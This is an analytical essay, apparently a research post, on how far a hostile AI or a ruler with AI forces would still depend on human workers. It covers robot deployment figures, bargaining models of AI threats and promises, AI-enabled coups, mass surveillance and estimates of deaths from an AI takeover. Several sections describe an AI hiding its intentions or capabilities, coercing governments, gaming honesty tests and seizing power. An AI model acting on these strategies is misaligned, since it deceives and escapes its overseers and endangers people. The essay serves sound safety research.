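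Lee's scepticism comes partly from experience. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. This is good evidence about how slowly people roll out new machines, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI does much of the engineering, as Cotra expects. She also thinks AI might discover an entirely different technology that makes today's factories unnecessary. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

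### Robots and factories in late 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is now rising rapidly. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, up 432 percent on a year earlier, as estimated by the research firm IDC. But about 70 percent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data.

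Suppose manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year. By the end of 2036 they will have made about 100 million, the lower of two figures Lee mentioned for a robot workforce. Nearly all of them will still be running if each robot works for ten years, but only about a million will be if each lasts a week. Output could grow much faster. Tesla has begun to build its Optimus robot on a production line and hopes to make 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, though Elon Musk said that getting there would take at least a year.

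Most humanoid robots do specialised jobs and often need a person to control them remotely, according to a September announcement by the International Federation of Robotics (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). A federation official said that carmakers were trying out fewer than a hundred humanoids in each plant (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, The Straits Times).

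City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts factory where humanoids load parts with a success rate above 98 percent. They take 35 to 40 seconds to do what a skilled worker does in about 15. A robot that tries to load a part every 40 seconds for 20 hours a day makes 1,800 attempts. At a 98 percent success rate, 36 of those attempts fail, and a person may have to sort out each failure. Kris Hauser, who heads Samsung's robotics laboratory, said that factories need about 99.99 percent, according to Business Today's *Samsung's first humanoid robot is almost here*. At that rate, the robot would fail once every five or six days.

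Most factory robots don't look like people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. Some robots help make the hardware that AI runs on. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes a system that is already plugging memory cards into servers at a Shanghai factory.

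Samsung wants AI to run its factories by 2030, and its chip division has set up a team to bring in robots. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) noted that reports about the team left out how often people would have to step in. Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (2026) presented the plan as a way to end the bargaining power of workers who had just won a dispute over bonuses. Once a factory can run without workers, they lose the power to stop it, whether a company or a hostile AI controls it.

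The number of robots has moved in the direction Cotra expected, but their speed and reliability still give Lee good reason for doubt. We can't infer from either how many people the whole supply chain still needs, which is what Cotra most wants to know.

### Why the number of people matters

Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. Neither had counted them. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

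She thinks the number of workers needed matters because a hostile AI could more easily find or coerce a small workforce than a large one. Suppose one adult in a thousand would work for the AI out of fear, for money or because they wanted it to win. The world has roughly 6 billion adults, so that would be 6 million people. The AI would be 24 million short if it needed 30 million workers, but would have 600 candidates for every job if it needed only 10,000.

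A small workforce would also be easier to control. Ten thousand workers and their families could live in a few guarded towns, and the AI could treat them well using few resources. They might reasonably believe its promise to protect them, even if it treated everyone else terribly.

But these workers would have to be in the right places and have the right skills. Cotra suggested that an AI might use people with no special training, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thought this might become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he doubted that people would put up with it. He also thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is so spread out.

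A small group can also have a lot of bargaining power if nobody else can do its job, as Iran's oil workers showed in 1978. If only 200 engineers could repair an essential machine and they all refused, an AI would have to meet their terms or break their resistance. If 20,000 people could do the repairs, the AI could go to the next engineer whenever one refused. In Mohseni's model, when an AI can get the same thing from any of several identical groups, each group gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. So a hostile AI would gain most from needing fewer workers if it could also replace them easily.

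### An AI that bargains with governments

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman described how a hostile AI might deal with governments before it could survive without people. He imagined an AI that could kill most of the world's people but ran in data centres that governments could still destroy. Governments would hesitate to destroy them if they expected the AI to retaliate. He compared this to negotiating with a nuclear-armed state rather than dealing with a criminal.

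The AI's first demand might be that governments leave it alone while it built robots and factories that could keep running without people. That demand is a form of deterrence, but the AI would probably also need help building them, and could try to get it with rewards as well as threats. It might offer its most advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind its rivals, in exchange for land, workers and equipment. It might also threaten leaders personally and promise to spare countries that cooperated.

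Holden Karnofsky similarly suggests in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, that AIs could recruit people with deception, threats or "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. With enough allies and weapons, the AIs could make people hesitate to attack them, as people hesitate to attack many relatively small countries.

Patel objected that governments would surely rather lose most of their people than permanently lose all power to an AI. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a chance to survive, catch up with the AI or find that its promises were true. They could not tell whether it was lying, but that would not necessarily lead them to choose death.

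Patel also doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build an army of robots. Shulman answered that each government would worry that another might accept the offer. If ten governments each had an 80 percent chance of refusing, and decided independently, the chance of all ten refusing would be only about 11 percent. The AI could also give governments something useful straight away, so they wouldn't have to take all its promises on trust.

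This is a good reason to think some government might accept, but one may not be enough. An AI that still needed today's supply chain would need mines, factories and specialists in many countries, and some of those countries could refuse to supply it or attack its new ally. Shulman agreed that dependence on supply chains would limit an AI that revealed itself early. Large data centres are also easy to find and attack. He expected these limits to matter less as the AI improved its allies' weapons and built its own industry.

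Shulman's historical example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spaniards were few, and most of the fighters who overthrew the empire were local people with their own reasons to hate it. Spain later subjugated these allies too. The example shows that people sometimes help a dangerous newcomer to defeat a familiar enemy. But governments dealing with an AI would have this history as a warning, while the Spaniards' allies could not have known that Spain would subjugate them.

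In Shulman's central scenario, the AI makes no threats until it is ready. People don't know that it is hostile, so they build the robots and factories themselves, for profit or because they fear a rival country. The people who run power stations already keep AI systems running without being threatened. An AI that can hide its intentions doesn't need anyone to believe its promises of restraint, so the fourth premise constrains only an AI that has to make its demands openly.

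### How falling dependence changes threats and promises

An AI that threatens people openly faces the same decision rule as any other coercer, but its dependence on people lowers both t, the chance of harm after defiance, and u, the chance of harm after compliance. If an AI killed everyone who ran its power stations, it would lose the electricity it runs on, so a threat to kill everybody is hard to believe. For the same reason, it is easier for people to believe that the AI will spare them if they comply.

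An AI's dependence on people would not protect everyone. Even if it needed 50 million people, they would be only 0.6 percent of the world's 8.3 billion. A threat against a country with no important mines or factories might be quite believable. But those 50 million workers need food, medicine and spare parts that other people provide, and they might stop working if the AI killed their relatives. The number of people the AI could kill without harming itself is therefore smaller than it looks, and may be very hard to work out in advance.

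An AI's dependence on people also falls gradually. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three milestones for any industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce at least something without people. At "parity", the industry would lose more output without AI than without people. At "supremacy", it would produce more without people than with them. With each step, an AI would lose less by harming the people who work for it.

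The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect a threat. As in the earlier examples, the harm (H) is 100 and the target puts a value (V) of 30 on what the AI demands.

| | AI needs most workers | AI needs a few workers | AI needs nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after defiance (t) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance of harm after compliance (u) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| (t − u) × H | 15 | 50 | 5 |
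| Better choice for the target | Defy | Comply | Defy |

With these numbers, the AI has the most influence in the middle, because its threat is too weak at first and its promise is too weak at the end. The last column assumes the AI has a reason to harm people, such as a use for their land or energy. An AI that no longer needed people might leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing if bargaining failed.

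But a target in the middle column can look ahead to the last one. Suppose it thinks that complying would give the AI an 80 percent chance of becoming independent. Its chance of harm after complying is then the 30 percent it faces now, plus the chance that it survives this stage and suffers later:

**0.30 + (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.804**

The threatened side is now about as likely to be harmed if it complies as if it refuses, so it should refuse however terrible the threat. The AI's demand makes its promise to spare people less credible, because the AI is asking for the means to stop needing them.

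An AI that depends on people won't necessarily treat them well. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only because it needs what they provide. An AI that could produce 40 percent of its output alone would give them at most 60 percent of the resources, and one that could produce 95 percent alone would give them at most 5 percent. An AI that bargains well might give them even less, only enough to keep them working. Being able to damage the AI if bargaining fails can also give people influence, but Mohseni expects the same amount of damage to matter less as the AI becomes more productive.

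### Why people might fight early

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He thinks AI and humanity would be unusually likely to fail to reach a peaceful settlement that would be better for both than war, partly because the AI's power would keep growing.

As a simple example, suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100 now and something else worth 100 in ten years. War destroys a fifth of whatever they fight over. People would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 percent chance in ten years.

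If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes, which are now worth 160 in total, so people can expect 70 percent of 160, or 112. If they keep the peace, the AI might let them have all of the first 100. But in ten years people could expect only 8 from a war, so the AI would have no reason to offer them more than that. They would end up with 108, so they would do better to fight today.

Both sides would prefer peace if the AI could promise people 15 in the second round instead of 8. People would get 115 in total and the AI would get 85, more than the 48 it could expect from fighting now. But once the AI was stronger, it would have no reason to give people the extra 7. This is a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if both sides know all the numbers.

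Goldstein adds that the AI might strike first because it expects people to attack. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* similarly suggests that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power. Gradual changes give the two sides more chances to adjust the bargain. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in what AI can do.

Mohseni applies the same reasoning to a choice short of war. In his model, people can stop AI from becoming more capable and independent. They do so if they expect that allowing it would leave them worse off, even when both sides could have gained from a later agreement that the AI was able to guarantee. This gives a capable AI a reason to hide its capabilities. An AI that cared about people might also hide them if it valued being allowed to continue, so catching an AI doing this would not prove that it was hostile.

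The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose war would again destroy a fifth of the prize. If the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance of victory, it expects to get 64 percent of the original value from fighting. If people think they have a 60 percent chance, they expect 48 percent. These add up to 112 percent, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

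Such disagreements seem likely, since nobody has fought this kind of war before, researchers find AI abilities hard to measure, and people may underestimate an AI because they think of it as a tool. Goldstein says his model wouldn't apply to an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. But an AI that still needed people to keep its electricity on would not yet be that powerful, however intelligent it was.

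### Accepting a doubtful promise to gain time

Replying to Patel, Shulman challenges the idea that a target will refuse because it expects the AI to betray it later. A government that faces destruction today may accept an unreliable promise to gain time. Before the AI breaks the promise, engineers might regain control or other governments might agree to help.

In the earlier example, if the government thinks it can use the delay to reduce the AI's chance of becoming independent from 80 to 30 percent, the chance of harm after complying falls from 0.804 to 0.489. The gap between t and u is then about 0.31, and multiplying it by 100 gives 31. This is slightly more than the 30 the government would give up, so it should comply.

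The rule also treats death next week and death in ten years as equally bad, though most people would think the ten years were worth having. When the threatened harm is everyone's death, even a small improvement in the chance of survival could justify a large concession. Shulman's reply is therefore convincing when the government is nearly certain that the AI will carry out its threat if refused, but much less convincing if the government thinks the AI is bluffing because it still needs people.

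The time also has to help people more than it helps the AI. In the Warsaw ghetto, the promises that gave people a reason to wait also made the killing easier. An AI that asks for two years without interference presumably expects to be stronger by the end. A government could accept the demand while preparing to resist, but it would have to hide its preparations from the AI, perhaps while using computers that the AI had already broken into.

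A more promising response is to comply only with the parts of the demand that don't reduce the AI's dependence on people. Leaving an existing data centre switched on gives people time and leaves them in control of its electricity, but helping to build a robot factory gives away some of the influence they would need later. The AI could insist on the factory, but the government would learn more about its plans from each further demand.

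### Whether people could believe an AI's promise

An AI might find it easier than a human ruler to prove that it was sincere, because researchers can do something like copying it many times and counting how many copies break a promise when they think nobody is watching, which is impossible with a person. Shulman suggested creating situations in which an AI seems to have a chance to take over, and using tools to look inside it for signs of lying.

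Such tests have serious weaknesses. An AI that recognises a test may behave well only until it is over. Researchers can copy an AI's code but can't yet tell from it whether the AI will keep a promise, which Goldstein lists as another reason for misunderstanding. They also need access to the AI. If it were threatening governments from computers it controlled, it could choose which copy to show researchers, who would have to find a way to check that the same program was running everywhere else.

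An AI might also be able to bind itself to a promise, for example by giving control of something valuable to a program that it couldn't alter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make commitments can build trust but can also make extortion easier. An AI that could prove it would punish everyone who refused and spare everyone who complied would bring t close to 1 and u close to 0. That would solve the coercer's main problem, so people might be safer if an AI couldn't make such commitments. The paper also points out that these commitments may be believable only if people can't intervene, so people might have to give up the power to stop the AI to be able to trust it.

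In other ways, an AI's promises would be harder to believe than a government's. An openly hostile AI would have no record of keeping agreements with countries it had threatened. If it had many copies, a promise by one might not bind the others. It might also replace itself with a more capable system that had different goals, much as a new president can abandon a predecessor's deal. People might have little to threaten in return. Shulman doubts that such an AI would care much about losing individual copies as long as some survived.

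Goldstein adds that AI and people lack many of the conventions that help human enemies limit wars. Two countries can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. That would make it harder to find a rule that both sides could recognise and that protected something each valued.

Trading in small steps could help for a while. An AI might provide a new medicine, wait for a government to supply some equipment, and then provide another. The government could check that the medicine worked, but that wouldn't show whether the AI would restrain itself once it had everything it needed. If each delivery of equipment made the AI less dependent, the last one would remove its reason to keep trading. It would then have little to lose by cheating, like a ransomware gang that expects few further payments.

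Mohseni raises the same problem with giving AIs legal rights to own property and make contracts, which Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed as a way to encourage peaceful trade. These rights give an AI a reason to cooperate as long as future trade is worth more to it than breaking the rules. Once it no longer benefits from trading with people, someone must be able to enforce the contracts against it.

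An AI's promise might be most convincing if the AI remained dependent on something people control, such as its electricity or a part only they can make. It would then suffer if it broke its word, so people wouldn't have to trust its intentions. But a hostile AI that wanted to become self-sufficient would be unlikely to accept this for long. Mohseni therefore recommends making binding arrangements while people can still stop AI from becoming independent, though he warns that these arrangements would have to hold against a system that might later outthink whoever enforced them.

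## An AI attacker, or a ruler with AI forces, that no longer depends on people

An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep some people alive and working. Eventually, machines could do that work instead. Machines could also end a human ruler's dependence on his subjects, perhaps sooner, because they could replace his soldiers and officials long before they could replace everyone an AI needs to make its chips.

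### How soldiers stop a coup

In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought explained how military coups succeed. He drew on Naunihal Singh's argument in the book *Seizing Power* that plotters have to convince the army they have already won. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will join whoever looks likely to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them. Some gather the senior commanders in a room, tell them that everyone has agreed, and see whether anybody objects.

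A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know they are the majority. In Kuran's account, the same uncertainty keeps people from protesting.

Plotters still need the rest of society after a coup. Davidson mentioned a junta in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because so many people were unhappy with how it ruled. In established democracies, plotters rarely seize power in the first place, since soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

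### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could fill the army and the ministries with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself and have each generation build the same loyalty into the next. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

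In one of the report's scenarios, a country in a tense dispute with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Davidson thinks American law might permit a robot army that simply obeyed the president, although he believes this would go against the spirit of the Constitution.

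Davidson suggested that the ruler might need only 10 percent of the robots to take power if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Once in power, he could use machines to replace workers who went on strike, and later his own supporters. If that worked, he would no longer have to fear a strike like the one by Iran's oil workers in 1978.

Forethought raises several objections to its own argument. AI systems won't automatically obey whoever is in charge, and there would probably be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the army. The danger also depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Governments can buy military AI from several companies, divide command of it among many officers, and install off-switches that work whatever the AI decides. If many groups have equally good AI, they can also keep each other in check.

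A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, and access to the best AI is not always equal. *The coup that arrived early* cites Project Glasswing, in which a small coalition of organisations controls access to capabilities that Forethought considers useful for a coup. The paper says the coalition's intentions appear genuine, but Forethought's concern about exclusive access doesn't depend on bad intentions.

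The argument is convincing if the machines are already in place and obey one person. Reaching that point is harder, because legislators, officers and engineers have to approve, buy and install them. These people could refuse, but they would have to do so years before any coup, over a contract or a line in a technical specification. An engineer who leaves a robot's chain of command vague may not realize what that could allow, whereas a soldier ordered to fire on parliament knows what he is being asked to do.

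### Governing with machines

Machines could also do much of the supervision that makes government expensive. The ruler who needed 200,000 inspectors to check 40 million official decisions a day could instead use about 4,600 copies of an AI, if each copy took ten seconds to check a decision. Forethought expects that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level systems by 2030.

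Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a ruler could audit every opponent's taxes and prosecute every minor offence without passing any new laws.

Physical work costs more. Forethought cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. By Quinlivan's rule, a restless country of 40 million people needs 800,000 security personnel. If each works 2,000 hours a year, the total is 1.6 billion hours, which would cost $28.8 billion a year at $18 an hour and $1.6 billion at $1. But this assumes a robot that can do a police officer's job, and the humanoids now loading car parts are far from able to do that.

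The ruler would still lack knowledge that his officials had never written down, such as which pump at the waterworks is about to fail. He could have a machine record the engineer's work for a year before it replaced her, or he could fit sensors to the pumps. Either way, he would need her help for a while, and she might guess that he planned to replace her.

Forethought compares a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, since neither depends much on its citizens' prosperity. The evidence that oil helps rulers stay in power is weak, but a fully automated economy would not need even the workers that an oil state does, so the effect could be stronger than any in the historical data.

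### Whether people could rebel

In his interview with Shulman, Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten the United States with old weapons. Shulman replied that in both wars American forces could destroy any fixed position they chose, but under the ethical, legal and reputational limits they accepted, they couldn't stop local people from attacking them. He thinks AI would be overwhelmingly good at stopping such attacks.

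He reasoned that billions of smartphones already carry cameras and microphones, and that there could be enough AI to monitor what they record. He also described an idea from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which everyone has to carry a device that could kill them if they rebelled. Satellites and other sensors could find anyone without one. He concluded that an insurgency would fail under such a system, so people would have to prevent the takeover much earlier.

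How many people an AI could watch depends on its computing power. Suppose it can process 10 quadrillion words in six months. Shared among 8 billion people, that is about five words per person per minute. Someone talking says about 150 words per minute, so the AI could follow about 270 million people continuously, or everyone if it had thirty times the capacity. It might be able to watch everyone with less than that, because most people are silent most of the time and most aren't organising a revolt.

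In Shulman's scenario, surveillance becomes cheap and whoever controls it stops caring about civilian deaths. Cheap surveillance without the killing of civilians would make rebellion harder but not hopeless, because whoever locates a rebel still has to arrest him. Killing civilians without good surveillance has often failed to end resistance. The two together might succeed, but no government has ever had both on the scale he imagines, so the history of insurgency can neither confirm nor refute his argument.

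Even this system would rely partly on compliance, because people would have to carry the device. If the AI often killed people who had done nothing, more people would risk fleeing to the hills. But the AI would require only that they not rebel, and they could see whether their obedient neighbours were living safely.

### Whether a ruler with loyal machines needs legitimacy

Davidson conceded that a president with a robot army would probably still want people to consider him legitimate, so he would use no more force than necessary. He might order drones to send protesters home rather than shoot them. This fits the view that legitimacy saves a ruler money, although the earlier tax example suggests that the saving would be small if policing were cheap.

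Weber thought a ruler's hold on his staff mattered more than his subjects' beliefs. If the staff are AI systems, whether they obey depends on how they were trained. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* notes that many parts of the document guard against concentrations of power. But *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that the constitution leaves it extremely unclear how Claude should act if the people giving it orders have no right to do so.

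These are questions about legitimacy, although they concern how machines behave rather than what anyone believes. If an AI workforce refuses to serve a ruler who took power illegally, he needs either a legal claim to office or a different workforce. A ruler who can train his own AI avoids this problem, as long as the engineers obey him and the training works.

A ruler may not be able to tell whether his AI forces are loyal to him. Davidson pointed out that a president might stage a coup with AI that seemed loyal but was secretly pursuing other goals, and later lose power to it. Roman emperors also risked being overthrown by their Praetorian Guard, but other Romans could understand the guards' ambitions, and an emperor could look for allies elsewhere. A president who had replaced his army, police and advisers with copies of one system would have no other forces or advisers to turn to.

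### What an AI would want from people

An AI that ruled for itself would have no reason to preserve people for their labour once machines could do the work more cheaply. Patel put to Shulman an argument he thought was originally Shulman's, that conquerors couldn't simply kill everyone because much of a region's value lay in its people. An AI might not have this reason to spare people.

Shulman answered, "That depends". Settler colonies had already shown that a conqueror may value land more than the people living on it. But even an AI with no use for people might avoid fighting them if it had rivals. A lion that attacks a neighbouring lion may die in the fight, and if it wins, it has removed only one of its many competitors while the others rested.

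Losing economic value is different from losing power, and the philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether powerful AI must disempower people at all. He distinguishes power over others, which is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to achieve one's own aims. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, but her patients also become able to do more. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, technology and energy help with almost any goal. This argument concerns the power to achieve one's aims, so it doesn't show that people must lose whatever an AI gains.

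Bales then describes three ways in which people could lose out:

- domination, in which AI has illegitimate power over what people do
- incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives
- disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops

An AI that wants to dominate people still faces some of the old requirements, such as compliance, because domination involves getting people to act. An AI with a different goal would not need anyone to obey it. It could, for example, take the farmland people live on, or settle the rest of the galaxy without asking them.

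Bales thinks an AI would have a reason to control people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control them but weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance. This zone may not exist, or AI may pass through it quickly. However strong an AI became, it could still endanger people by taking resources, because it could want the land even if it neither needed nor feared the people on it.

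Much then depends on the AI's goal. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute would gain little from controlling a continent, whereas one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more resources. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI is vastly more capable than people and has unlimited ambitions of this kind, but he considers the arguments for these assumptions speculative and the question unsettled.

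### Whether trade would serve an AI better than conquest

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects AI systems to gain power mostly by legal means. They could sell their labour, buy property and work their way into management. People could retire on the proceeds while their own influence over the economy gradually declined. He thinks AI abilities will probably improve smoothly, which would leave a long period when AI systems benefit from cooperating with people and with each other.

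Barnett also objects to the claim that powerful agents with different values will naturally use violence. He points out that he doesn't share the values of most people on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

This is a fair objection to a sweeping claim, but its evidence comes from a world where people have roughly similar abilities and need one another. Police and courts protect Barnett from stronger neighbours, and the people who staff them want the same protection for themselves. AI systems could have laws that protect one another but not people. European settlers similarly enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from people whose claims they ignored.

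Suppose an AI can either share an economy worth 100 with people through trade or try to conquer them. Conquest would destroy a tenth of the economy and has a 90 percent chance of success, and the AI gets nothing if it fails. The expected value of conquest is then 0.9 × 90, or 81, so the AI should fight if it could get 60 by trading, but trade if it could get 95.

If the AI can win 99 percent of the time and would destroy only 1 percent of the economy, conquest is worth about 98 percent of the economy to it. Trade is then better only if it gives the AI more than that. Barnett's case is therefore strongest when conquest is risky, or when people have so little left that taking it isn't worth even a small risk. In the second case, everyone might be comfortable, but humanity would have almost no say in what happened next. Bales would call that disenfranchisement. Barnett doesn't think a peaceful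 transfer of influence would be very bad, partly because he expects future AI systems to have feelings and interests that deserve respect.

Critics also doubt that people could distinguish an AI that sincerely wanted peace from one that kept its agreements only until it was strong enough to break them. Both would behave well while courts and armies could still punish them. People threatened by a coercer have the same problem when deciding whether to believe its promises, although here the AI is profiting from its agreements rather than making threats.

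### Whether an AI in control would kill people

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers what would happen if hostile AI seized nearly all power. Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people now alive would die and that the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent, but he stresses that these figures are rough and the subject is very speculative. The estimates don't apply to Barnett's peaceful future, because Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AI gets by trading with people and largely keeping its word.

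He thinks the largest danger would be industrial growth. An AI that covered the planet with factories could boil the oceans without wanting to hurt people. But keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Over the long run, the delay would use up less than a billionth of the AI's available resources, so even a very slight concern for people would be enough for it to spare them.

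Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care at least this much at about 85 percent, because of its own preferences or because somebody else, perhaps an alien civilisation, might reward it for sparing people. He gives a 20 percent chance that such weak concern would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or about 70 percent. After some adjustments, for example because the AI might care a good deal more, he arrives at these chances of extinction:

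| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

They add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. He expects about 35 percent of people to die if humanity survives, which brings the average share of people killed to roughly half.

A commenter on the post accepted the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter argued that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way could probably also have prevented the takeover, and that an AI that cared in a distorted way might prefer simulated people who praised it all day. The two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about partly successful training, and neither can be checked against a real case because no hostile AI takeover has happened.

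The cost of keeping people alive may also matter less than the risk. Let b be the value the AI places on people's survival, c the cost of sparing them, p the chance that the survivors later defeat it, and L what it would then lose. It has a reason to spare them only if:

**b > c + p × L**

Suppose the AI stands to lose everything, so L is 1, and it values people's survival at a thousandth of that. Even if sparing them means giving up only a billionth of what it has, the AI should kill them if it thinks their chance of defeating it is more than about one in a thousand. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the same point with the question "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The survivors might find a flaw in its software or build another AI to fight it.

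Greenblatt allows for this by counting deaths from the takeover separately, and he doesn't expect an AI's slight concern for people to prevent many of them. He thinks a weaker AI would probably kill more people, because it would have more trouble winning and keeping power while they were alive. But it might also need human allies for a time, which would give it a reason to kill fewer.

The problem of making a promise believable is reversed here, because people would have to convince the AI that they would not rebel, which might be very hard. Surveillance would help the AI believe them, since people who can't plot in secret are less dangerous. The system that Shulman thinks would make rebellion impossible might therefore also make it safe for an AI to let people live.

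### Rival AIs

These arguments mostly treat AI as a single ruler. If several AI systems held power, each would need the others to keep agreements about territory, energy and weapons, and could use threats to get them to comply. The fourth premise, about believable restraint, would apply to those threats even if no people were involved.

An AI that ruled over other AI systems would also need a way to make them carry out its orders. It could use exact copies of itself, but copies working in different places and learning different things might come to disagree. It might then need inspectors, rewards or rules that its subordinates accepted, much like a human ruler who can't be everywhere.

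Competition between AI systems might help people. Bales suggests that people could ally with some systems against others, and that even less capable AI under human control could reduce an attacker's advantage. An AI planning an attack would have to guard against its other enemies as well as its victims. But people could form these alliances only if the rival systems had a use for human allies. A state with no army, industry or secrets would have little to offer, although it might still control a useful port.

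Rivalry could also make people's position worse. Greenblatt warns that AI systems racing to expand might not spare people if that put the AIs at a disadvantage. A month's delay leaves an AI's rival about 6 percent larger if their industries double every year, and twice as large if they double every month. The delay would make almost no difference over a million years, but the slower AI might not survive the first year. The AIs could all agree to wait if each could check that the others were waiting too.

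### States that can still retaliate

Governments might keep weapons that could survive an attack and do serious damage in return. Bales thinks this could persuade even a selfish AI to leave Earth to people and take the rest of the galaxy. Earth would be a tiny share of what the AI could have, and giving it up would avoid a risk to the rest.

Shulman is less confident. Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so the goals that survive this may not include keeping any particular copy running. An AI might accept a war that destroyed most of its machines if a few hidden sites could rebuild everything. He acknowledges that such a site would have to be enormous with present technology, or use manufacturing methods that nobody has invented yet. Until an AI had such a site, governments could threaten something it needed.

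Retaliatory weapons also give the AI a reason to disarm whoever has them. In the inequality above, they make it more dangerous for the AI to leave people alive, but the threat of retaliation also makes it more dangerous to attack them. The weapons protect people best if they are hard to destroy and the AI believes people will use them only in response to an attack. Governments would then be the ones making a threat, and they would also need to promise believably not to strike first.

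### An AI that wants people's consent

Some possible goals would make an AI depend on people even if it had all the machines it could use, though what it needed from them would vary with the goal. An AI that wanted only to keep humanity from dying out could destroy the natural world and house some people in a shelter, which Greenblatt considers compatible with very slight concern for them. An AI that wanted people to be healthy and comfortable would have to do much more for them, but either AI could make every decision without anyone's agreement.

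If an AI wanted people to agree freely to what it did, it could not get that agreement by force. A robber can threaten a safe's owner into giving up the combination, and the combination will still open the safe, but agreement given under threat is not free. The AI would have to make proposals that people could refuse, and leave them alone when they did.

But it might also try to change what people wanted. Bales points out that shaping other people's beliefs and preferences to suit you is one way to exercise power, and an AI that controlled most of what people read and heard could do this very well. Whether people kept any real influence would then depend on what the AI counted as consent. If a signature or a vote was enough, it could arrange to get one, but if consent also depended on how people had made up their minds, it would have to let them hear the case against it.
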